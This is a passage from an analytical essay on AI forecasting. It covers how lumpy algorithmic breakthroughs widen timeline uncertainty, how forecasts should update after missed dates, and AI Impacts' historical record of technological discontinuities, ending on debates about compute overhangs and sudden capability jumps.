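A trend line through the average would be the same in both columns. It would forecast the first column well but match almost none of the likely outcomes in the second, where the gain after five years is 0, 5, 10 or more, with nothing in between.

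A single step of 5 orders of magnitude is extreme. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was worth about 2.5 orders of magnitude at the scale of 2023 models. Suppose half of all progress comes from steps of that size, arriving once every five years on average, and the other half from small ideas, arriving five times a year on average. The standard deviation over five years is then about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The large steps account for 96 per cent of the variance, so even a forecaster who knew everything about the small ideas could barely narrow the range.

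The same reconstruction gives a rough idea of how concentrated past progress was. The number of equal-sized ideas that would have produced the same variability is the square of the total gain, in orders of magnitude, divided by the sum of the squares of the separate gains. If the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and everything else are treated as three ideas, that number is about 1.8. So a decade of algorithmic progress in pretraining may have depended on luck about as much as if two equal ideas had produced it. Because the transformer's gain was spread over years of scaling, a forecaster who estimated s from year-to-year variation in the record would underestimate the uncertainty over ten years.

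Data on other technologies suggest a spread between the two columns. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also have larger shocks. Epoch AI's best guess is that AI methods improve tenfold a year. If Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationships held at that rate, the standard deviation over five years would be 1.4 to 2.7 orders of magnitude, given ten years of past data and the correction for persistence. This is a long extrapolation, because the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3-fold a year.

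Jumps may also be hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components and found that 78 per cent of substantial advances in 29 capabilities were over within a year. They then tried to predict the next advance in 204 capabilities. Forecasts based on past advances did not improve when they added data on the products on sale and competition between manufacturers. AI researchers may have better clues than a parts catalogue provides, but this result gives little reason to expect that commercial data will reveal when a jump will happen.

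### Two explanations with different dates

The jump model assumes that the forecaster knows how progress works. But people disagree about whether scaling will reach the goal, and a forecast has to cover both possibilities. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, scaling reaches the goal in 4 years, with a standard deviation of 1 year. In the second, two ideas are missing, and researchers find them one after the other at a rate of 0.1 a year, so the average wait for both is 20 years.

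| Years from now | Chance of success if scaling is enough | Chance if two ideas are missing | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 84% | 9% | 47% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% | 63% |
| 20 | 100% | 59% | 80% |
| 30 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The combined median is 5.3 years, but the 90 per cent point is about 30 years. If researchers could look for both ideas at once, each at the same rate, the 90 per cent point would be about 22 years. The mean is 12 years, and there is only a 7 per cent chance that success comes within two years of the mean.

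The median is also sensitive to the probability that scaling is enough, because it falls in the gap between the two cases. It is 4.8 years if that probability is 60 per cent, 7.3 years at 40 per cent, and 10.6 years at 30 per cent. Two people can therefore seem to have very different timelines even if they agree on the date in each case and disagree only fairly mildly about the probability.

Patel gave a real forecast of this kind in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He summed it up as "this decade or bust", but explained that he meant a lower chance per year after 2030. He argued that limits on chips, power and money will stop training compute from growing fourfold a year into the next decade. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the easy ones would be running out. In the example above, the chance of success in the next year also falls, from 26 per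 cent after four years without success to about 4 per cent after seven.

Averaging forecasts that rest on different assumptions also widens the range. When Epoch AI combined the five forecasting models in its review, it got a 10th percentile of 2032, a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile of 3022. The median is 2052 in Bio Anchors and after 2100 in three of the other four models. Epoch AI interprets the very late dates as futures in which AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen. The combined figures depend heavily on how much weight each model gets.

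### What a missed date should change

Each year without success counts against the case that predicted success by then. In the example, the probability that scaling is enough changes as follows:

| Years without success | Probability that scaling is enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 3% |
| 7 | 0.2% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. If scaling were enough, there would be only a 0.135 per cent chance of still waiting after seven years, compared with 84 per cent if two ideas were missing:

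$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.00135}{0.5 \times 0.00135 + 0.5 \times 0.844} \approx 0.0016$$

The forecaster initially expected to wait about five years. After seven years of waiting, the median for the remaining wait is more than twelve years. This longer estimate is a reasonable response to the evidence, although critics could easily mistake it for an excuse. A forecaster who kept the scaling case and only moved its date back by four years would be ignoring the evidence from the delay.

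The shift is this large only because the scaling forecast was so precise. If its standard deviation were two years instead of one, seven years of failure would leave it with a probability of 7 per cent. Broad forecasts lose even less. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Toby Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Its most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 per cent chance that such AI arrives by then and puts his median at 2030. If an observer equally trusts Kokotajlo and a sceptic who gives a 5 per cent chance by 2028, and that year passes without such AI, trust in Kokotajlo's view should fall only from 50 to 43 per cent. Ord worries that the public reaction would be much harsher, because most people treat a named year as a deadline.

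The example also ignores all evidence except how much time has passed. A forecaster should keep more confidence in scaling than the table suggests if models are still improving quickly in year seven and doing most of the work that the goal involves, and should lose confidence sooner if they stopped improving in year three. Forecasters should be willing to move their dates earlier as well as later, as Kokotajlo did in early 2026. Later that year, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again, with somewhat more confidence, because its model and evidence had improved. But that model has no term for a missing breakthrough, so better data on coding agents can narrow the forecast for what happens if current methods are enough, while leaving considerable doubt about whether they are.

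### The early tail

If a forecast assumed that no ideas were missing, it is right to allow for them by keeping the forecast and adding some later dates. But a forecaster who already expects progress to depend on ideas has to widen the range in both directions, because a discovery that might take fifteen years might also come next month. In the comparison of small and large ideas, the few-large-ideas case reaches a gain of 5 after a median of 3.5 years, earlier than the five years it takes with many small ones, and has a 10 per cent chance of reaching it in about six months.

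That result depends on one large idea being enough to reach the goal. If the goal required a gain of 5.1, it would take a second large idea, and the average wait would double from five years to ten. With many small ideas, it would take only one more step, adding about five weeks. Whether large ideas make an early date more likely therefore depends on how big the required gain is compared with a typical jump.

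The early dates deserve attention even when they are unlikely, because people would be least prepared for them. Ord compares a government that ignores them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. His own distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. The late dates also affect what is worth doing now. Ord estimates that a book on AI policy takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book would probably still be in time. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may be putting too much effort into the earliest dates.

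### Why the spread may be wider still

The variance formula for jumps assumes that ideas arrive independently, but in research one discovery often makes several others possible. If ten small ideas always arrive together because they follow from the same advance, their ten gains of 0.1 behave like a single gain of 1. With one such group a year, the standard deviation over five years rises from 0.7 to 2.2, even though every idea is still small.

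*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found clustering of this kind in data on 6,700 tasks, including 385 AI tasks on which researchers had tried more than 10,000 algorithms. New records, meaning attempts that beat the previous best result, came in bursts, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take. The variance in the number of records grew roughly as the square of the mean, so the spread did not shrink relative to the total as more records came in. It would have shrunk if records had arrived independently at a constant rate, because the variance would then equal the mean.

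They explain this with a model in which researchers sometimes try a completely new approach and otherwise refine the best one so far, one component at a time. Each successful refinement lets researchers improve the next component, which produces a burst. However, they counted records per attempt, so their data can't show how large each gain was or how many years it took. A field that makes ten times as many attempts each year may quickly get through a long run of attempts without a record. Some of the variance may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, whose results would differ even without clustering.

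Uncertainty about the rate of discovery has a larger effect over longer periods. Suppose, in the case with many small ideas, that the rate is equally likely to be 5 or 15 a year. The average rate is still 10, but the standard deviation over five years rises from 0.7 to 2.6. Over twenty years, random arrivals alone give 1.4, while the unknown rate raises the total to about 10. The error doesn't average out over time, because the forecast gets the rate wrong in the same direction every year. This uncertainty corresponds to the t²/m term in the random-walk formula, and it would remain even if ideas arrived at regular intervals.

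A forecaster may also fail to notice that the rate has changed. Suppose effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year for eight years, then by half an order of magnitude a year for the past two. The ten-year average is 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, so a five-year forecast based on it will be too high by 2 orders of magnitude if the slower pace continues. Using only the last two years removes that bias, but it reduces m from 10 to 2 and makes the random error about 50 per cent larger.

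Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the sixteen yearly changes they tested, which suggests that most of their technologies did not change pace often. A long record is less reliable for AI, because capability trends broke in 2024 and OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026. There is less than a year of data on this faster decline, so someone who extends it to 2030 has a very short record (m) and a long horizon (t), and should give a very wide range.

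### When small ideas average out

The main objection to widening forecasts is that technology trends are often smooth even when inventions arrive unevenly. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) gives one explanation. In its simulations, each new design combines existing ideas, and a long series of such inventions produces steady exponential improvement. Farmer and Lafond's results also support the objection. Several trends in their data changed direction, but they concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

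The objection is strong when the gains are numerous, similar in size, mostly independent and found at a roughly constant rate. In the jump model, the spread relative to the average total gain is one divided by the square root of the expected number of ideas, so a hundred expected ideas give a spread of 10 per cent. Reaching a hundred ideas takes ten years at ten ideas a year, but five hundred years at one idea every five years. The objection therefore probably applies much better to training data than to model architecture, where the transformer dominates.

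A broad index of capabilities can also rise smoothly while the abilities it covers improve in bursts, because a pause in one offsets a jump in another. This smoothness makes the index easier to predict. It helps much less in forecasting a goal that depends on one particular ability, such as learning a new job from experience, because gains in other abilities can't make up for the lack of that one.

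The range of a forecast depends on how many ideas are missing, even when the average wait is the same. If twenty small ideas are missing and researchers find one a year on average, the average wait is 20 years, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If two large ideas are missing and researchers find one every ten years on average, the average wait is also 20 years, but the standard deviation is 14. Someone who thinks AI needs twenty small ideas can be fairly confident that it won't arrive within five years, but someone who thinks it needs two large ones should give that about a 9 per cent chance.

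## How sudden were past technology transitions?

Farmer and Lafond found few large breaks in technology trends, but they mostly studied costs, which manufacturers work steadily to reduce. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden progress on many other measures, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarises the results. Ten events each moved at least one trend clearly ahead by more than a century of earlier progress, and five more moved one ahead by between ten and a hundred years. (Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

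### How to measure a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers first decide whether the trend before an advance looks more like a straight line or an exponential curve. They then calculate how many years that trend would have needed to reach the new level, and subtract the years that actually passed. A result of at least ten years counts as a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred counts as a large discontinuity. A researcher also judges whether the advance clearly departs from an established trend, and calls the jump *robust* if it does. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, even a big departure from the best-fitting line may not mean much.

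The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how this works. Until 1858, ships carried every message between Europe and North America. The fastest average crossing speed rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, or about 0.211 knots a year. The cable could carry a message of 140 characters in roughly four hours, equivalent to about 455 knots. At the old rate, ships would have needed

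$$\frac{454.8 - 14.15}{0.2113} \approx 2{,}085\ \text{years}$$

to get that fast. Subtracting the two years that had passed leaves 2,083, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives the jump as 2,085 years.

The size of the jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If ship speeds were growing exponentially, at 1.7 per cent a year, the 32-fold gain equalled only about 200 years of progress at that rate, which is still a large jump but a tenth of the size.

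How sudden the change was also depends on the length of the message. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send by cable, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). Grace calculates that at that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) also uses a broader measure, the amount of information a technology can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it, and finds no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015.

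The cable failed within weeks, after about 400 messages, because an engineer raised the voltage and destroyed the insulation. Lasting service began in July 1866 with a cable almost 80 times faster, which produced a second jump of 1,335 years. People had plenty of notice of both jumps, since Samuel Morse's line between Washington and Baltimore had opened in 1844, 14 years before the first cable and 22 years before the lasting one. Grace attributes most of the eight-year gap between the cables to a lack of support, and thinks the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have changed the date by years.

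### The ten largest jumps

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | About 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
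| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 6,800 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

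The five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years came from HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, the Burj Khalifa, and pellets that a rocket launched into space in 1957. Another 48 events departed from their trends by ten years or more, but Grace did not find them remarkable because the earlier data were too unclear.

Several of the ten cases owe more to someone's willingness to build something extreme than to a new idea. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a huge ship would be a good one. Its owners never filled its holds, and on many measures nobody built a bigger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air. The previous record was about a mile by Grace's account, though nearer ten in AI Impacts' own data. The gun was inaccurate and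 its barrel wore out quickly, but the German army wanted it to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun some time earlier but had no reason to.

High-temperature superconductivity is closer to what people mean by a breakthrough. In 1957 physicists developed a theory that seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The first sign of a new approach came in 1986, when researchers found superconductivity at about that limit in a ceramic, a surprising material. The large jump came about a year later, when a related ceramic superconducted at 93 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

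### Why the count is not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, partly by offering a reward, and then chose measures that looked likely to show a jump. It therefore treats 32 per cent as a loose upper bound on the share of technologies that jump.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were not looking for jumps. Its author read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24 per cent) had big discontinuities. The author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8 per cent of the list. In a comment, an AI Impacts researcher wrote that the group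 had already studied eight of the technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, so the guess of a third seems about right.

The essay also estimates how long such jumps take to arrive. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever came later. If about one technology in ten ever has a large, robust jump, and those that do have about a 1 per cent chance each year, the chance for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent in a decade. These figures are rough because they rest on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles.

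In AI Impacts' data, large robust jumps supplied on average 14 per cent of the progress across all trends, and 38 per cent in the trends that had one. Grace concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

### How the measure decides the result

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they were to what people wanted from a technology. A *feature*, such as a ship's size, is useful but isn't the main purpose. A *performance* measure, such as the weight of cotton a worker can clean in a day, is close to the main purpose. Some measures concern products, and others concern physical quantities, such as the energy of a particle accelerator.

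| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more per trend | Jumps of 100 years or more per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

When many people try to improve something, they tend to find the small improvements, which leaves less room for a sudden large one. The table supports this explanation, but not strongly, because the performance group has only six trends and the count for features includes doubtful cases. For example, the tonnage of Royal Navy ships has eleven jumps if the researchers compare it with straight lines and exponentials, but none if they use a curve that accelerates faster than an exponential.

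Some jumps happen because a technology has to pass a threshold before it can do the task being measured. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes needed another 16 years to gain the range, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, the transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected many years of gradual improvement all at once.

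With missiles, the threshold itself sets the size of the jump. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it must start fast enough to coast the whole way. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the most efficient launch to a distance R gives a horizontal speed of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 1,600 miles, this comes to some 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record at the time managed 288. A missile could not cross the ocean slightly faster than an aeroplane, so the first one to cross at all was bound to be centuries ahead of the trend. As Grace points out, someone who was watching rockets improve could have predicted this. Germany's V-2 rocket had reached an altitude of 85 kilometres by 1942, and the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile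 15 years later.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes cases in which a measure goes from zero to a positive number, because any gain from zero amounts to infinitely many years of progress. Its count of discontinuities therefore can't include an ability that no earlier machine had, however important that ability is.

A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* objected, more basically, that a historian who tries hard enough can find some measure on which almost any advance looks gradual, but that this may tell us little about how people experienced it. Whether a transition was sudden depends partly on the observer. Progress in European shipbuilding was fairly steady, for instance, but it can't have seemed so to the Aztecs.

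### Penicillin and syphilis deaths

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds that American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015 never fell suddenly by more than ten years' worth of progress. AI Impacts had expected a jump in the treatment of syphilis because penicillin cures it and is one of the most celebrated discoveries in medicine. The largest departure from the trend was a fall worth about five years of progress around 1940, before penicillin was widely available; in June 1942 the United States still had only enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten patients.

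Syphilis deaths were already falling for reasons other than penicillin. Salvarsan, an arsenic-based drug, had been available since 1910 and had seemed just as miraculous when it was new. The government had begun a national campaign against syphilis in 1938. Doctors reported cure rates above 90 per cent among patients who completed a course of arsenic and bismuth. Early cure rates with penicillin were around 85 per cent, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of a cure.

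Penicillin's advantage over the older syphilis treatment was that patients could tolerate it. The older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days. Assuming nearly everyone completed the course, the share of patients cured rose from roughly 23 to 85 per cent. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and syphilis* suggests that, if little had improved since Salvarsan, the drug might be worth thirty years of progress or more on this measure, but the data to check this don't exist.

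Penicillin took 16 years to reach large numbers of patients. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, doctors first gave it to a patient in 1941, and American factories were mass-producing it by 1944. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, attributes about ten years of the delay to scepticism and disagreement about the drug's chemistry and its value as a medicine. Fleming himself insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Even once penicillin was widely available, its effect on deaths was gradual.

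### Nuclear weapons

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb in August 1945, six years and eight months after the discovery.

Experts gave little warning before 1939. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction soon afterwards, but didn't know of an element that would sustain one. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bombs were used, even physicists generally did not think them possible. Opinion changed quickly once fission was discovered. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls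 calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or so of uranium-235. Their estimate was far too low, but they showed that an aircraft might be able to carry such a bomb. Until they tested it, the scientists who built the bomb disagreed widely about how powerful it would be, and some expected it to fail.

Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive energy per weight. Gunpowder was about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 was 1.85 times as powerful. Explosive power had therefore grown by about 0.11 per cent a year over more than eleven centuries, doubling about every 600 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a gain of more than 11 doublings, or about 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also fits the earlier trend in other ways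 and finds a jump of more than 3,000 years.

The same page finds no clear progress on cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. An additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and the average was about $111,000 including development. The comparison makes the bombs look relatively more expensive than they were, because the TNT figure covers only the explosive. Still, an official who followed only the price of explosive energy would have seen nothing unusual in 1945 and missed the main military change, which was that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

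People disagree about why nuclear weapons brought such a sudden change. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, argues that the reason was physics. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and in her comparison the weakest nuclear fuel has about a thousand times the energy of the strongest chemical one. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb that is too small or badly contained doesn't explode at all. On this account, even a tiny research programme spread over centuries would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to a powerful one.

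A commenter replied that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Low-grade plutonium produces a bomb that blows itself apart before it releases much energy, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, which had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. These examples refute the claim that nuclear explosions have to be huge, but they do less to weaken Grace's argument about energy per weight. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it still released about 400 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT.

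Korzekwa puts more weight on the effort. New technologies usually begin as poor versions of themselves. The first laser, for example, was too dim to photograph well enough for publication. Korzekwa thinks nuclear weapons were an exception because the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them, had to produce a usable weapon quickly and secretly from extremely scarce materials. Without those constraints, its engineers would probably have built at least one test device that was useless in war. One objection is that such a device would have needed the same scarce uranium or plutonium, and anyone who had enough for a test had nearly enough for a weapon. About 90 per cent of the project's $20 billion to $26 billion cost, in 2014 dollars, was spent on factories and on producing that material.

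Physics seems to explain the size of the jump in explosive power better than effort does, though it allowed a wide range of sizes. By weight, complete fission of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy as TNT, and the first bombs achieved a small fraction of that. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that by 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT. Effort explains the date of the jump, since other countries later built bombs for much less money, and Grace suggests that the United States paid so much because it wanted them before the war ended. A peacetime programme might have taken decades, but its first working bomb would still have been far more powerful than any chemical explosive.

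### When one technology replaces another

The jet engine had a more typical history. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930, and a German jet aircraft first flew in August 1939. The official airspeed record that year was 469 miles an hour, held by a piston-engined aircraft. In November 1945 a British jet raised it to 606. The record had risen by about 13 miles an hour a year since 1903, and at that rate the gain would have taken 10.5 years. It took 6.5, so the jet put the record only four years ahead of the earlier pace. Part of that lead reflects the war, when engineers built faster aircraft but nobody set official records.

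The jet's larger effect was on the rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump between 1903 and 1976 worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It came in 1956, 17 years after the first jet flight, when a much better jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles an hour. That gain equaled 19 years of progress at the previous average of 16 miles an hour a year. Over the next nine years, the record grew by 129 miles an hour a year.

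The land speed record for cars also rose faster after a new technology arrived, by 1.8 miles an hour a year before jet-propelled cars appeared and by 164 a year afterwards, according to AI Impacts (2019). Measured against the trend across the whole record, no jump equalled more than ten years of progress. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, but average crossing speeds doubled in about 50 years under steam, compared with about 300 under sail. Optical fibre shortened the doubling time of telecommunications performance from six years to two.

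Grace found that 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check, but if it holds up, a jump is a sign that further fast progress is likely. Korzekwa notes that computer hardware is an exception, because Moore's law stayed smooth while the underlying technology changed several times.

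Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). Performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, often more than once. Most of the technologies did not follow the S-curve that business textbooks often describe, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits, while its replacement starts below it and overtakes it once. Some rival technologies overtook each other repeatedly, and the performance curves of others never crossed. A flat stretch was therefore poor evidence that a technology had reached its limit, which is a reason for caution in interpreting any plateau in AI.

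Their steps are not necessarily discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense. If a technology stands still for twenty years and then makes twenty years' worth of progress in a day, AI Impacts records no discontinuity because the technology has only returned to its trend, even though the change is abrupt for people living through it.

### Uneven progress in algorithms

Algorithms are a closer comparison for AI than bridges or ships, since an improved algorithm needs no new factory. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and more than a thousand research papers. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had gained at least as much from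 better algorithms as from better hardware.

The average rate of improvement across all 113 families would thus be a poor forecast for any one family. The gains can also be abrupt, because a better method, such as the faster way of sorting described earlier, takes effect as soon as a programmer installs it. However, Sherry and Thompson studied well-defined problems such as sorting, where someone can prove how many steps a method needs. An AI system depends on many methods, so a large improvement in one may barely change the system's overall performance.

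The two AI trends that AI Impacts examined were fairly smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but that trend was based on just two years of earlier competition results.

### The conditions that went with jumps

The lead times below run from an early public sign of each idea to its effect.

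| Transition | Size of jump | Early sign | Time until the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph | 2,085 years | Morse's line, 1844 | 14 years to the first cable, 22 to lasting service |
| Transatlantic flight | 351 years | First powered flight, 1903 | 16 years |
| Intercontinental missile | About 500 years | V-2 rocket, 1942 | 15 years |
| Nuclear weapons | About 6,800 years | Discovery of fission, 1938 | Under 7 years |
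| High-temperature superconductors | 140 years | First ceramic superconductor, 1986 | About 1 year to the record |
| Penicillin, on syphilis deaths | No jump of 10 years or more | Fleming's discovery, 1928 | 16 years to mass production |
| Turbojet, on airspeed | About 4 years in 1945, 19 in 1956 | Whittle's patent application, 1930 | 15 years to the speed record |

In these cases, a large jump did not mean a short lead time. The telegraph's jump was about 15 times the superconductor's, but its lead time was more than a decade longer. Lead time also depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction instead of the discovery of fission gives nuclear weapons a lead time of 12 years. The public had almost no notice, because governments kept the work secret until they used the bomb.

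Jumps were most common when a technology had to cross a threshold before it was useful for a given purpose, as with aircraft range and critical mass. They were also common on measures that few people were trying to improve, and when somebody suddenly spent far more than anyone had before. A new physical principle helped in some cases but didn't guarantee a jump. The jet engine relied on one, but engineers could build and sell mediocre jets, so they improved them in public, one model at a time.

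AI resembles the jet engine in that companies sell imperfect models, release new ones every few months, and compete hard on the abilities that customers and benchmarks measure. It also resembles the Manhattan Project, because the largest training runs are expensive and secret, and a company may finish one before outsiders know that it has a new method. There is less room for a surprise jump in spending than there was in 1942, because the largest companies already invest enormous sums. It is much harder to say whether AI has a threshold like critical mass, and the history of other technologies doesn't settle the question.

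Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also makes AI look smoother than it is. When methods improve threefold a year, the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer equals a little over five years of progress. Even if it had arrived all at once, it would have been too small for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. At the rate explosives were improving before 1945, a 352-fold gain in their power would have equaled about 5,100 years of progress.

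## Could one new idea cause a sudden jump in AI capability?

The history of other technologies doesn't show whether AI has a threshold like critical mass. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it probably does, and that whoever crosses it could take a system from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson think AI will improve in smaller steps that many companies take at about the same time. Whether a new idea causes a sudden jump depends partly on how much hardware is already available when someone discovers it.

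### Chips that wait for an idea

Suppose a small team shows that a new training method works in a run of 10²¹ FLOP, and the method needs 10²⁷ FLOP to reach its full ability. If the team's budget grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(10^{27}/10^{21})}{\log(4.1)} = \frac{6}{0.613} \approx 9.8$$

If a company has already built a cluster of 200,000 chips for its existing models, the team can skip most of that wait. The table uses the same illustrative chip as before, which sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

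| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof | 10²¹ | 200 | 3 hours |
| Small test | 10²³ | 2,000 | 28 hours |
| Large test | 10²⁵ | 20,000 | 12 days |
| Full run | 10²⁷ | 200,000 | 116 days |

The four runs take a little over four months. Engineers also need time to find out why a method that worked at one size fails at the next. Even if that took six months, scaling up the method would take less than a year instead of ten, which is why a compute overhang can make progress abrupt.

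An overhang affects how fast the jump happens more than how big it is. Suppose a new method matches the old one at 10²¹ FLOP, then gains on it as quickly as the transformer gained on the LSTM, by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. By 10²⁷ FLOP its compute-equivalent gain is 2.4⁶, or about 190. Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year, so this equals a little over two years of progress. That would disrupt the whole industry, but it falls far short of a leap from obscurity to superintelligence. Anyone who expects such a leap has to believe that the new method will improve on present ones by much more than the transformer improved on the LSTM.

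### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds

Yudkowsky's main evidence that one new idea could cause a sudden jump is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain machinery as people, and relatively few genetic changes separate the two species. Yet people have traveled to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks like chipping stone and outwitting each other, and the resulting minds could also do nuclear physics. He infers that a small change in a mind's design can greatly widen what it can do.

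In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared such a jump to a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a population of 1,000 has practically died out after 10,000 generations. If the figure is 1.001, the population grows to about 22 million, although a physicist who looked only at the design would see a change of 0.2 per cent.

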